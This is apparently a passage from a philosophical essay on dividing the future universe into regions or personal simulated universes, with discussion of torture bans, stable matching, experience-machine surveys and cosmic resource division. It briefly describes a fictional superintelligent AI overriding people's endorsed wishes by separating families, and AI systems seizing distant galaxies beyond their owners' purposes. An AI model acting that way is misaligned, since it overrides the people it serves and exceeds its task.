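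If the preferences survive reflection, perhaps people needn't know what would upset them. Prude could live in a region that gets no news of Lewd. Whether this helps depends on what he wants. Suppose we offered him a pill that would make him believe Lewd had given up the book. If he took it gladly, he wanted peace of mind, and a region without news could provide that. If he refused because Lewd would still be reading, ignorance would only hide the problem from him. Endorsement on reflection also requires him to be informed, so a life he would reject on learning the facts doesn't qualify. He could knowingly choose to live without news, but Agnes might consider the same choice cowardly, so this solution may not work for everyone.

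The last possibility is a bargain. If Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, Prude's score rises from −2 to −1 and Lewd's from 1 to 2. But each then wants to break his promise. Enforcing the bargain would require watching Prude read and searching Lewd's bedroom for the book, and they moved to separate regions partly to avoid this kind of intrusion.

Payments would be easier to enforce in some cases, but they would give people a reason to lie about what they want. If Prude will pay Lewd not to read Lawrence, a neighbour with no interest in novels could claim to want to read him too, in the hope of being paid. Moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less, can work better when the stakes are large and the promises are easy to check. But a bargain still leaves Prude reading a book he hates, when he wanted nobody to read it,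 so he is better off but doesn't have the life he would endorse.

### A person who can't accept torture anywhere

These responses may seem good enough for Prude, because most readers don't think he is entitled to what he wants. Miriam's case is harder. She is a doctor who has treated survivors of torture for thirty years and would like to retire to a fishing village. Every process of reflection she accepts leads her to the same ideal, in which she lives in the village and nobody anywhere is tortured.

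A defender of partition could argue that Miriam's life consists of the village, her friends and her work, while torture in another galaxy is a misfortune for other people. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that supports this distinction. You meet a stranger with a deadly disease and strongly want them to recover. Years later, when you have forgotten the meeting, they do recover, and you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that their recovery made your own life go better.

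But ending torture has been the purpose of Miriam's working life, unlike the sympathy someone once felt for a stranger, and if torture continues, that work has partly failed. The proposal also promises her a life she would endorse, not just wellbeing, and a person can refuse to endorse a comfortable life because of what makes the comfort possible. The authority that keeps raiders out of her village would also keep rescuers out of a region that practised torture. If she accepts the partition, she accepts that protection for the torturers too, and she could reasonably think this made her complicit.

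If the authority ignores her preference, she doesn't get the life she would endorse. If it honours her preference, it has to forbid something in every region, which may prevent other people from living lives they would endorse.

In the simplest case, where the victims are unwilling, only the torturer loses anything from a ban on torture, and the life he wanted required someone who didn't want to be there. The victims don't have lives they would endorse, so the proposal has already failed for them, and a ban helps it give people the lives it promised. Bader points out that a restriction has no effect in a utopia where nobody wants to join the kind of community it rules out. This ban comes close to that, since no victim would choose such a community.

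This gives the authority a way to treat Miriam differently from Prude without deciding whose values are better. Miriam wants for the victims what they want for themselves, whereas Prude wants to overrule Lewd about Lewd's own reading. The authority could enforce a preference about how other people live only when those people would, on reflection, want the same thing for themselves. Regardless of what is true about souls, that rule also excludes Konrad's campaign.

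The rule doesn't cover everything Miriam might count as torture. Suppose a sect puts its adult members through three days of agony as an initiation, and they would endorse it however long they thought about it. If Miriam's ideal rules this out, she and the sect can't both have the lives they would endorse. Or suppose a region creates people who want to suffer, or trains them from birth to want it. Their agreement satisfies the rule as it stands, but Miriam would say that someone had manufactured it. Animals raise a further problem because they can't reflect on their lives. If she thinks that what a wolf does to a deer is as bad as torture, honouring her ideal would mean removing the wolves from Runa's valley.

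Her ideal also allows no torture at all, which makes it very hard to achieve in a world with many regions. Suppose each of a million regions independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing torture. On average, ten regions would contain it, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. A partition with a strict ban might satisfy Miriam if she could endorse a world with very little torture that people were working to end. But if she could endorse only a world with none, even a ban that worked almost everywhere would probably leave her without the life she wanted.

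A ban would also limit what regions may do, because someone has to be able to inspect them. This would burden people who never hurt anyone. Agnes's order, for example, might have to admit inspectors because of what happens in a region she has never heard of.

### Goods that depend on having more than others

Felix doesn't want to control anyone, but he is also a problem for premise 2 because he wants to be the finest singer alive. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called such goods positional, meaning that they are worth having because other people have less of them. If one person at a parade stands on tiptoe, they see better, but if everyone does, everyone makes the effort and no one sees better. Hirsch thought education was partly positional, since a degree helps less in getting a job when every other applicant has one.

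A stranger in another region who practises enough can frustrate Felix's wish to be the best singer, even though the wish sounds self-regarding because it concerns his own life. Felix could have his perfect city, a devoted audience and a voice that improved every year, and still not get what he wanted because somebody ten thousand light years away sang better. Premise 2 can therefore fail for people who have no opinion about how anyone else should live.

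More resources wouldn't help either. Suppose Felix's city has 8 concert halls, a rival city has 10, and Felix wants his to have the most. If both cities double their number of halls, the rival still leads, 20 to 16. Even with an unlimited supply of halls, only one city could have the most. Competition like this could use up a great deal of matter, since each city would have a reason to keep building even when it had far more halls than it needed.

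A partition can help people who care about local rank. Suppose 50,000 singers each want to be the best in their own community. Only one can succeed if they all share a community, but splitting them into 1,000 communities of 50 lets 1,000 succeed, which is much better but still only 2% of them. Communities can also admire different things. Nozick suggested that a society could reduce differences in self-esteem by having no common view of which abilities matter most. If a community of 50 people valued 50 different skills, each person could be the best at one of them.

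That works only if people care most about the skills they are best at. Felix may be the best baker in his city and not care about baking. It also requires that people compare themselves only with their neighbours, and recordings make it easy to compare oneself with everyone. If Felix were the best singer in his region, he could stop being satisfied with that after hearing a better singer from another region.

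Groups sometimes compete for rank just to be safe. Agnes's order may want to be better armed than Konrad's only because it expects Konrad to attack if it isn't. If Konrad's order wants to be the stronger for the same reason, at least one of them must fail. But both could be safe if a common authority reliably prevented invasions.

Felix's wish might change in a similar way on reflection. He may find that he valued first place as proof that his songs were good, and never really wanted other singers to be worse. A better singer elsewhere would then be no loss to him, and he might even learn from them. But he and a thousand other singers might reflect for years and each still want to be the best, and then no division of the world could give all of them the life they would endorse. Even if Felix gave up that wish, he would still need people who wanted to come and hear him sing.

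## Lives that need other people

Under premise 3, the other people a life needs would also choose to be there. This condition is easy to meet for Felix's audience, because anyone who likes his songs can replace a listener who leaves. But most people want to share their lives with a particular husband, daughter or friend, and each of those people has ideals of their own.

Suppose Otto, Felix's drummer, has fallen in love with Agnes's friend Clara. However long he reflects, he would endorse only a life with her, but Clara doesn't love him and would rather live without him. If anyone may enter any region, Otto will follow Clara each time she moves away, and they will never settle. If residents may refuse newcomers, Clara can keep him out, and they will both stay where they are. That rule is clearly better, because Clara is entitled to turn him down. But it leaves Otto with a life he doesn't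 endorse, and no other way of drawing the borders would help him. He may get over her, and on reflection he might want to, but some people would rather keep loving someone without hope than become a person who no longer does.

Mutual love can also cause problems. Miriam, the doctor, wants to retire to a fishing village, her husband Tomas wants to live in Felix's city, and her grown son Jonas wants to live in Runa's valley. Suppose each of them gets 5 points for living in their preferred region and 4 points for each family member who lives with them.

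| Arrangement | Miriam | Tomas | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone in the region they prefer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All three in the village | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| All three together, taking equal turns in each region (average) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

If they all live in the village, Tomas and Jonas will stay, because staying is worth 8 points and leaving is worth 5. But Tomas still lacks the life he would endorse, which is in the city with his family. At any time, at most one of the three can have everything they want.

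If the preferred region is worth 10 points instead of 5, the family splits up. Tomas gets 8 in the village and 10 alone in the city, so he leaves, and Jonas leaves for the same reason. Taking turns would give each of them 11.3 on average, more than the 10 they get apart. But each would be tempted to leave when it was somebody else's turn, so the plan works only if they trust one another to keep to it. In a single town, they would have stayed together and had 8 points each, so partition makes all three slightly better off by their own scoring, even though it breaks up the family.

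### When no grouping lasts

Miriam's family at least settles somewhere. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, first published in 1962) gives an example in which people can never settle. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan have to share two cabins, two to a cabin. Ada likes Ben best, Ben likes Cleo best, Cleo likes Ada best, and all three like Dan least. They can pair up in only three ways.

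| Cabins | Who would rather share | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ada with Ben, Cleo with Dan | Ben and Cleo | Ben prefers Cleo to Ada, and Cleo prefers Ben to Dan |
| Ben with Cleo, Ada with Dan | Cleo and Ada | Cleo prefers Ada to Ben, and Ada prefers Cleo to Dan |
| Cleo with Ada, Ben with Dan | Ada and Ben | Ada prefers Ben to Cleo, and Ben prefers Ada to Dan |

If Ben and Cleo leave the first arrangement for each other, they produce the second. Cleo and Ada then pair up, which produces the third, and Ada and Ben pair up again, which restores the first. This cycle can occur even if all four are perfectly well informed and can move without any difficulty, whatever Dan wants.

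The difficulty disappears when people fall into two groups and each person wants a partner from the other group. Gale and Shapley proved this for equal numbers of men and women by describing a procedure that always works:

1. Each man proposes to the woman he likes best.
2. Each woman who has received proposals keeps the man she likes best waiting and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list, and the women again keep only their favourites.
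4. When every woman has received a proposal, each marries the man she has kept waiting.

The procedure leaves no man and woman who prefer each other to their spouses. If John prefers Mary to his wife, he must have proposed to Mary earlier and she rejected him for someone she liked better. A woman only exchanges a man for one she prefers, so Mary also likes her husband better than John. With four couples, the procedure takes at most ten rounds.

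The same method assigns students to colleges with limited places, and a region that admits a limited number of people is much like a college. So if people cared only about which region they lived in, and each region had a fixed ranking of applicants, a stable assignment would always exist. Gale and Shapley also proved that when applicants apply to regions, rather than regions making offers to applicants, each applicant does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. The roommates have no stable assignment because they care about who they live with, and not just which cabin they get.

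Even a stable result may disappoint everyone. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, with four men and four women, the only stable set of marriages gives seven people their second choice and one man his third. In another, with three couples, the marriages are stable when every man has his first choice and every woman her last.

Economists call the more general problem a hedonic game. People sort themselves into groups of any size, and each person cares only about who is in their own group, which fits premise 2 well. In 2001, Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez identified a condition that guarantees a stable grouping, one that no set of people would leave together. Every set of people must contain a group that all its members like best among the groups that could be formed from that set. We can then form that group, whose members won't want to leave, and repeat the process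 with whoever is left. The roommates fail this condition because no two of Ada, Ben and Cleo are each other's favourites. The three economists also showed that a stable grouping can fail to exist even when people judge a group by adding up how much they like each member.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson (2002) studied a weaker kind of stability, in which no single person would gain by moving to another group that was willing to have them. They proved that such a grouping exists if people add up their feelings in this way and any two people like each other equally. The grouping with the highest total score is stable in this sense. If someone could gain by moving, their old companions would lose as much as that person lost by leaving them, and their new companions would gain as much as that person gained by joining. The total would rise, which is impossible because it was already the highest.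 This reasoning doesn't apply to Otto, because his feelings aren't mutual.

A larger population can help people who want a certain kind of companion. Suppose there are two people just like Ada, two like Ben and two like Cleo, and nobody wants to live with their own double. One Ada can live with one Ben, the other Ben with one Cleo, and the other Cleo with the other Ada. One person of each kind then has their first choice and the other has their second. Nobody can do better. For example, the Ada who lives with a Cleo would prefer a Ben, but one Ben already has a Cleo and the other already has an Ada, so neither would gain by switching to her. This works only if people don't care which Ada, Ben or Cleo they live with. Felix can treat his listeners as interchangeable, but Miriam wouldn't exchange Tomas for a similar man.

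### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy's personal simulated universes avoid the problem by not requiring real people to fit together. Yampolskiy divides the job of giving an AI system humanity's values into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that researchers will complete the first, uses personal universes to skip the second, and sets aside the third. Assuming that the first can be completed already assumes most of premise 1. If a system couldn't determine which of Ines's two reflective selves to follow, it couldn't determine what universe to make for her.

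Each universe would follow its user's own coherent extrapolated volition and keep adjusting as the user's values changed. These universes needn't be comfortable. Yampolskiy imagines worlds that stay challenging at every level of skill, as a good video game does, and he would let users be kings, slaves or villains. If an early system understood its user badly, the user might have to phrase wishes very carefully. He quotes a wish for immortality from a defunct project that collected such wordings. It specifies how quickly the body should heal and lets the wisher die by repeating a phrase five times, but he thinks even this wording could go badly wrong.

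The user could be a copy of a person's mind inside the simulation, or a living person with robots looking after their body. Yampolskiy notes that a copy would be easier to back up or restore to an earlier state, while a living person would more clearly remain the same person. He also suggests copying someone at several ages and giving each copy its own universe. That would let one person have more experiences, but it would also create several people, each with their own claim to a life they would endorse.

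People wouldn't have to live entirely alone. They could visit one another's universes, perhaps as different characters, and their own universes would adapt to any new values they brought home. Two people could also share a universe if they accepted a set of values that satisfied both. Yampolskiy concedes that a shared universe would suit each of them less well, so he recommends a "divorce" option.

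This could help Miriam and Tomas a great deal. A simulated house could have a front door opening on the harbour and a back door opening on Felix's city, so neither would have to give up a region to have breakfast with the other. But if Miriam wants to spend her days at sea with Tomas, and he wants to spend his in the city with her, no arrangement of doors will help. They can compromise in a shared universe or divorce, which would give each the right surroundings but not the other's company.

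Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because Tomas can't ask to visit another universe, or to leave one he shares, if he doesn't know that others exist. The system could wake him now and then to ask what he wants, but each waking would remind him of what he was supposed to forget. If he had agreed to the forgetting beforehand, he would have endorsed entering that life, but he might not still endorse it after twenty years, when he no longer knew what he had agreed to.

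Yampolskiy admits several other weaknesses. People with extreme preferences might sabotage other universes. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people's wellbeing, even if they couldn't tell it from a real one. It would also be hard to measure how well a universe served its user. He suggests asking users while they are inside, showing them recordings of their lives while they are outside, and letting them compare other people's universes, but he warns that such measures are easy to abuse.

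Read literally, Yampolskiy's exception for agents who value others being less well served doesn't apply to Otto. He wants Clara to live with him, although she would be happier in a universe of her own. But he doesn't value her being less happy, and he would be delighted if she came to love him. Yet he may be worse off in a universe of his own than in a shared town, where he would at least see Clara at the market.

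On a broader reading, the exception covers anyone whose wishes, if they came true, would leave someone else less well served. That includes Otto, but also Tomas, who wants his wife with him in a city she doesn't like, and every parent who misses a grown child with other plans. This reading makes it more plausible that personal universes are better for everyone else, but the exception then covers many ordinary, affectionate people.

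### Companions made to order

A defender of personal universes could propose giving Otto a simulated Clara who loves him. Whether this gives him what he wants depends partly on whether she has an inner life.

Suppose Otto's partner laughs at his jokes and asks about his day but feels nothing, and Otto can't tell. Yampolskiy allows for universes with inhabitants like this, which philosophers call zombies. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky objected to romantic partners of this kind. He argued that human relationships are so complex partly because people sympathise with other minds, and that romance also contains elements of friendship, of negotiation with allies and of outsmarting enemies. Replacing romance with something simpler, he thought, would take away one of the richest parts of human life. He preferred to adjust real people's desires slightly so that the people suited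 one another better, though he couldn't show that those who disagreed had to share his preference.

A designer could make the simulated Clara as moody and surprising as the real one, so a lack of complexity can't be the whole objection. Otto wants Clara to love him, and a Clara who feels nothing can't do that. The lack of an inner life may matter less in a rival. A chess player can enjoy years of hard games against a computer. A simulated singer may be enough for Felix if he just needs someone better to chase, but not if he wants that singer's grudging respect, because a simulation without feelings can't respect him.

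Research on present-day AI suggests that people care who they are talking to, even when the words are equally good. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when people believed it was human. The work consisted of two randomised trials with 492 participants, according to The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections*. ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* describes nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people rated identical replies as less empathetic and less supportive when they thought a machine had written them.

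These results suggest that if Otto forgot that his Clara was simulated, he would feel as close to her as to a real person. They don't show that he would accept the arrangement beforehand. He might refuse, as Prude might refuse the pill, because he wants Clara's love and not just the belief that he has it.

If the simulated Clara does have an inner life, her love is real, but she is also a person, and the proposal promises each person a life they would endorse. In a short story about a failed utopia, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent AI system whose maker told it to make people happy, subject to 107 precautions, one of which forbids it to tamper with human minds. The AI concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially made partners could, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates a partner for each of them. Stephen, a married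 man, wakes up beside a beautiful woman who has existed for five minutes. She is conscious and kind, and she tells him that she would never have done this to anyone.

Stephen's wife and daughter will have long, happy lives, but he won't see them for decades. The system predicts that people will be considerably happier within about a week. It also knows that they would have objected to the instructions it was given if they had understood them, but its maker didn't program it to care. Stephen may well come to love his new companion, and his contentment would then be real, but he would have it because the system had overruled what he endorsed.

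The precautions also have a gap, since they protect the minds of people who already exist but let the system shape new minds in any way at all. Stephen's companion needs the kind of protection Nozick gave to imagined people, because the system made her to suit Stephen before she could have any view about it.

If she is free to leave Stephen, she might, and he would then be in the same position as Otto. If her maker designed her never to want to leave, her approval of their life is no better evidence than the approval of Nozick's imagined slaves. There are cases in between. A person made to enjoy fishing villages could still choose among thousands of them and among all the people there, so she would be much freer than a person made to love Stephen. But the freer she is, the less certain it is that Stephen will have her company.

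Generating inhabitants at random, as Bader suggests, would avoid designing anyone to love Otto, but it would be a strange way to relieve one man's loneliness because it could mean creating many other people. If one random person in a thousand would, on reflection, choose a life with him, he would have to create an average of 999 others before finding such a person, and each of them would also be owed a life they would endorse. Many of them would probably find partners among themselves, so the numbers needn't keep multiplying. If none did and all of them searched in the same way, they would create another 998,001 unsuitable companions on average.

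Copying a real person fails for a simpler reason. Miriam might ask for a simulated Tomas to keep her company in the village, but a faithful copy would want to live in the city. If the designer changed the copy so that he loved the village, he would differ from her husband on the point they used to argue about. Miriam might be happy with him. That would be enough if she wanted a husband who agreed with her, but not if she wanted Tomas himself to change his mind.

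### Whether people would choose the machine

Nozick asked a similar question in the same book as his framework. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in and took this as evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

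In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, who each read one of seven versions of the experience machine story. A large majority of those who read Nozick's version chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the people who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

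In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. About 24 students received each version. Weijers then tried to balance the two options with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

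| The choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for someone now living in reality | 84% (66 of 79) |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 54% |
| Leave the machine for a prison | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, with a much happier life in the machine | about 45% |
| Boris, with equal happiness either way | 90% (73 of 81) |

De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. De Brigard (2025) repeats this explanation in a book chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, and also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. His samples were small, and Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describes a rival explanation by the philosopher Basil Smith. Smith argues that anyone who leaves the machine loses all their relationships and has to start again,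 and that it is rational to want to avoid this.

Happiness matters too. Far more of De Brigard's students would leave the machine for Monaco than for a prison, and Rowland takes this to mean that many people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. His own result supports this, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. The forced choice still doesn't measure how strongly they preferred it. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that people's judgements about whether someone is happy, doing well or living a good life depend far more on that person's state of mind than on outside conditions. The preference for reality may therefore be widespread but fairly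 weak.

Many of the refusals were about other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by the philosopher Guido Löhr in which one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The encyclopedia treats such answers as breaking the rules, because Nozick told his readers to assume that nobody needed them outside. Setting them aside is reasonable in a test of theories of wellbeing, but they may be the most useful answers for premise 3.

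Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly, using a story about machines much like personal universes. Each machine permanently served one person and contained enhanced versions of the user's favourite people instead of real ones. Of 140 Americans surveyed online, 42% thought accepting a place would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same story, but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them. In that group, 68% would accept. So for many people, much of reality's appeal was that the people they loved were in it.

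None of these people had lived in such a machine or spent years reflecting on the choice, so their answers are only weak evidence about what they would endorse on reflection. If people tend to approve of whichever world they are in, as De Brigard's reversed choice might suggest, then waking someone in a personal universe and asking whether they want to stay won't tell us much either. The person who entered and the person who stayed out might each sincerely prefer the life they already had, like the two versions of Ines.

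A proposal can let people choose differently, but each person's choice changes what is left for others. Suppose the share of people who would enter rises steadily from 42% when none of their family and friends have entered to 68% when all of them have. At first 42% enter. Others then follow their family and friends, in smaller and smaller numbers, until about 57% are inside. Roughly a quarter of those inside entered only because other people had, and the 43% who stay in reality have lost, on average, more than half the people close to them.

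Visits between universes would soften that loss, but only if the people inside remembered those outside. If Tomas entered a universe and forgot the real Miriam, she would have her real village without her husband. Tomas wouldn't miss her, because his city would contain a Miriam who had always wanted to live there.

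## Dividing space, matter and places that exist only once

Tomas's simulated city would need hardware and power, and Miriam's village would need a coast with fish. Premise 4 is that there are enough resources for all the regions. For matter and energy, this looks like the safest of the six premises, at least while there are only a few billion people.

### Two galaxies each

Toby Ord estimated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. The expansion of the universe carries the others away too fast for anything launched today to reach them. *If the stars were given out today* combines Ord's figure with the common estimate of 100 billion stars per galaxy, which gives 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars. An equal division among the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive would give each person 2.4 galaxies, or about 240 billion stars.

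The true number may be lower. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts only about 4 billion galaxies that people could colonise, or just under half a galaxy each. Aliens may want some of them too. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies by the time it met another expanding civilisation. But even 100,000 galaxies would give everyone now alive more than a million stars, and a star like the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today. There would be enough matter for Runa to have a valley.

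Population growth changes this surprisingly fast. The table shows equal shares of Ord's 20 billion galaxies if the population grows by 1% a year.

| Years from now | People | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 billion | 2.4 galaxies |
| 89 | 20 billion | just under one galaxy |
| 500 | 1.2 trillion | 1.7 billion stars |
| 1,000 | 170 trillion | 11 million stars |
| 2,630 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about one star |

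Using the lower count of 4 billion galaxies would make the date in the last row only about 160 years earlier. A second universe of the same size would make it only 70 years later, because a population growing at 1% a year doubles in that time.

One star each is still plenty. If every star were as bright as the Sun and each person used as much energy as the average person does now, growth could continue for about 8,000 years before the energy ran out. But the speed of light would limit growth long before that. After 2,630 years, no ship could have travelled more than 2,630 light years, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. The volume of space people can reach grows at most with the cube of their travel time, and a population growing at a fixed percentage rate eventually outgrows it. Minds running on computers could also multiply much faster than families. If their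 number doubled every year, they would be down to one star each in 38 years.

Equal shares therefore last only if someone limits the number of new claimants. A rule could do this without limiting how many people exist. If Felix made nine copies of himself, the ten Felixes could divide his 2.4 galaxies among themselves without reducing anyone else's share. Runa's daughter could likewise inherit part of Runa's share instead of receiving a new one.

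That rule protects the neighbours, but it leaves the descendants of large families with less, though nobody chooses which family to be born into. If every couple in one family has four children, each generation gets half as much per person as the last, and after 38 generations they have about one star each. Descendants in a family with two children per couple would still have 2.4 galaxies each. Some people's ideals also conflict with any limit, since a person who wants as many happy minds as possible to exist will never think there are enough. Premise 4 holds only if the population stops growing, or grows no faster than people can reach new resources, so somebody has to keep growth within that limit.

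### Cutting and choosing

Even when there is enough for everyone, people may not get the parts they want. Mathematicians judge a division by two standards. It is proportional if each of *n* people gets what they consider at least 1/*n* of the total value, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

For two people, the old method of having one cut and the other choose meets both standards. Say Agnes and Felix have to divide a planet with mountains and a coast. Agnes values the mountains at 80 points and the coast at 20, while Felix values them at 30 and 70. Agnes doesn't know what Felix likes, so she cuts the planet into two pieces worth the same to her. One is five-eighths of the mountains, worth 50 points. The other is the rest of the mountains, worth 30, and the whole coast, worth 20.

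Felix values the first piece at about 19 points and the second at about 81, so he takes the second. Agnes gets the first, which she values at 50. Each has at least half by their own scoring, and neither would gain by swapping.

Felix came out ahead because he got to choose. If Agnes had known his tastes, she could have put all the mountains in one piece and the whole coast in the other. Felix would have taken the coast for 70 points, leaving her with 80. But she could guarantee herself half without knowing anything about him or trusting him. That helps when two sides are as wary of each other as Agnes's order and Konrad's army would be.

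With three people, a proportional division can still cause envy. Agnes might think she has 34% of a planet's value, Felix has 60% and Runa has 6%. She has more than a third, but she would rather have Felix's share. An auction can deal with larger numbers of people. If everyone starts with the same number of tokens, and the auctioneer finds prices at which people want exactly what is for sale, nobody has reason to envy anyone else, because they could have bought the same things with their own tokens.

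An envy-free division can still leave everyone with too little. If thirteen people each need a whole planet for their wilderness and only one exists, they can each get a thirteenth of it without envying one another, but none of them will have the life they would endorse. With billions of galaxies available, there are probably enough planets, and the more likely problem is that thirteen people want the same one.

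### Jerusalem, the Ganges and the house next door

Some things can't be replaced by a copy or divided without ruining them. *Stratified Utopia* gives the examples of Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges, which matter to believers because of where they are. In a comment, its author adds the contested case of the Temple Mount. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple there, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Neither cut-and-choose nor the space in 20 billion galaxies would resolve this conflict.

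The Ganges is easier to share because one pilgrim can bathe in it without stopping another, until it gets crowded. If a sacred site can receive a million people a day, everyone alive today could spend one day there within about 23 years. After 480 years of 1% annual growth, there would be a trillion people, and giving each of them a day would take more than 2,700 years. A popular place can therefore become too crowded even when everyone owns billions of stars.

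When only one group can have a place, that group can sometimes compensate the other. Agnes's order and a rival order both want the same holy hill. Agnes's order would give up as many as 60 planets for it, and the rival as many as 40. If Agnes's order takes the hill and gives the rival 25 planets, it gains the equivalent of 35 planets by its own reckoning, and the rival gains 25. Neither order would prefer the other's share. The same is true for any transfer of 20 to 30 planets.

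But the rival order may think that selling a holy hill is a sin at any price. Then whichever order goes without the hill will envy the other, however many planets it gets instead. A coin toss would give both orders the same chance, but the loser would still lack what it needs. The orders could take turns praying there, but that won't work if each wants a permanent building on the summit.

For many pilgrims, a simulated hill would have the same defect as Otto's simulated Clara. They want to stand where something happened, and it didn't happen in the copy. *Stratified Utopia* also suggests that this attachment might weaken with reflection, since people who learn to think in terms of fundamental physics may find it less obvious what makes a hill the same hill over time. But they might just as well conclude that physics was never why they cared about the hill.

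Earth is the largest thing of this kind. Its land, including deserts and Antarctica, comes to about 1.8 hectares for each person alive now. With a trillion people, each would have about 150 square metres. If most of them wanted to live on the planet where humans evolved, nearly everyone would have to settle for somewhere else.

People also want to be near one another, and most of the universe is too far away for that. A letter from Felix to a friend in the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to arrive. Simulation would help a lot, because a simulated city can have as many apartments overlooking the main square as it has residents, provided the hardware is close enough together for residents to talk without long delays. But simulation can't make more of the particular friends people want as neighbors.

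### Near things and far things

If most people want what is nearby and a few want as much as possible of everything, it may be easy to satisfy both groups. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about this possibility, distinguishes ordinary values (which it calls "mundane"), such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by friends, from cosmic values (which it calls "exotic"), such as creating as much total wellbeing as possible. Many people have both kinds of value.

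Ordinary values can be satisfied with limited resources. The essay's author says that learning the universe was ten times larger would make no difference to the part of them that likes weekend parties. Ordinary values also favour the near future and physical things. On cosmic values, twice the resources tend to be twice as good. These values also tend to give equal weight to all times, and to minds whether they run on brains or computers. So ordinary values favour Earth and its surroundings, while cosmic values favour distant galaxies, simulated worlds and the very far future.

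The essay imagines the universe divided into shells around Earth. The innermost is the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming, where people still have ordinary jobs. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies and eventually live in simulations. The outermost shells may contain no people, only matter arranged to produce as much value as possible according to some theory that present-day humans might not understand.

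The essay illustrates the bargain with numbers. Under ordinary values, all the near resources are worth 100 points and all the far ones are worth 1 point, while under cosmic values the scores are reversed.

| Division | Ordinary values | Cosmic values |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary get the near, cosmic get the far | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary get the far, cosmic get the near | 1 | 1 |
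| Cosmic get everything | 0 | 101 |

In the second row, each side has 100 of a possible 101 points, or about 99%. Under two standard theories of bargaining, parties who would otherwise split everything in half should choose that row. One theory maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other equalises their gains as a proportion of the most each could get.

But the last row shows that if the side with cosmic values could take everything, it would give up a point by agreeing to the division. That is very little to give up for peace, but a side that was certain of winning without losing anything would have no selfish reason to leave Earth alone.

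The essay describes this arrangement as desirable but gives it a probability of only about 5%, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Ordinary and cosmic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that point | 45% |
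| The division lasts | 30% |

The author calls this a naive multiplication, gives 5% to 10% in a later comment, and says more thought could easily change the figures. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. A civilisation that had managed the first three might be unusually good at keeping agreements, in which case multiplying separate estimates for each premise would give too low a total.

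The first premise gets the highest figure because the author expects several different processes to produce the same division. Traders would sell what they don't want. A single ruler with both kinds of value would use each resource for whichever purpose it suited best. Even armies would spend most of their strength on the territory they cared about most. The army example is the least convincing. One critic of the essay expected a real war to end with the winner taking everything, which seems more likely when the winner has cosmic values and no natural stopping point.

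The second premise could fail if one value system dominated, or if people built AI systems that pursued the stars for their own goals. The third could fail if someone with ordinary tastes told an AI system to make them as much money as possible, and the system went after distant galaxies that its owner had no use for. It could also fail if competition favoured groups that plan over very long periods, until few others remained. The author is less worried about people who want to own more than their neighbours, because a scarce house on Earth would probably impress those neighbours more than a cheap galaxy, just as nobody today shows off wealth by the weight of their possessions.

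As for the fourth premise, a division is more likely to last if territory is easier to defend than to attack. The author also prefers dividing space to dividing time. If the whole universe were used to serve ordinary values for a million years and cosmic values afterwards, someone would eventually come to Earth and turn its inhabitants and their sacred places into something more efficient.

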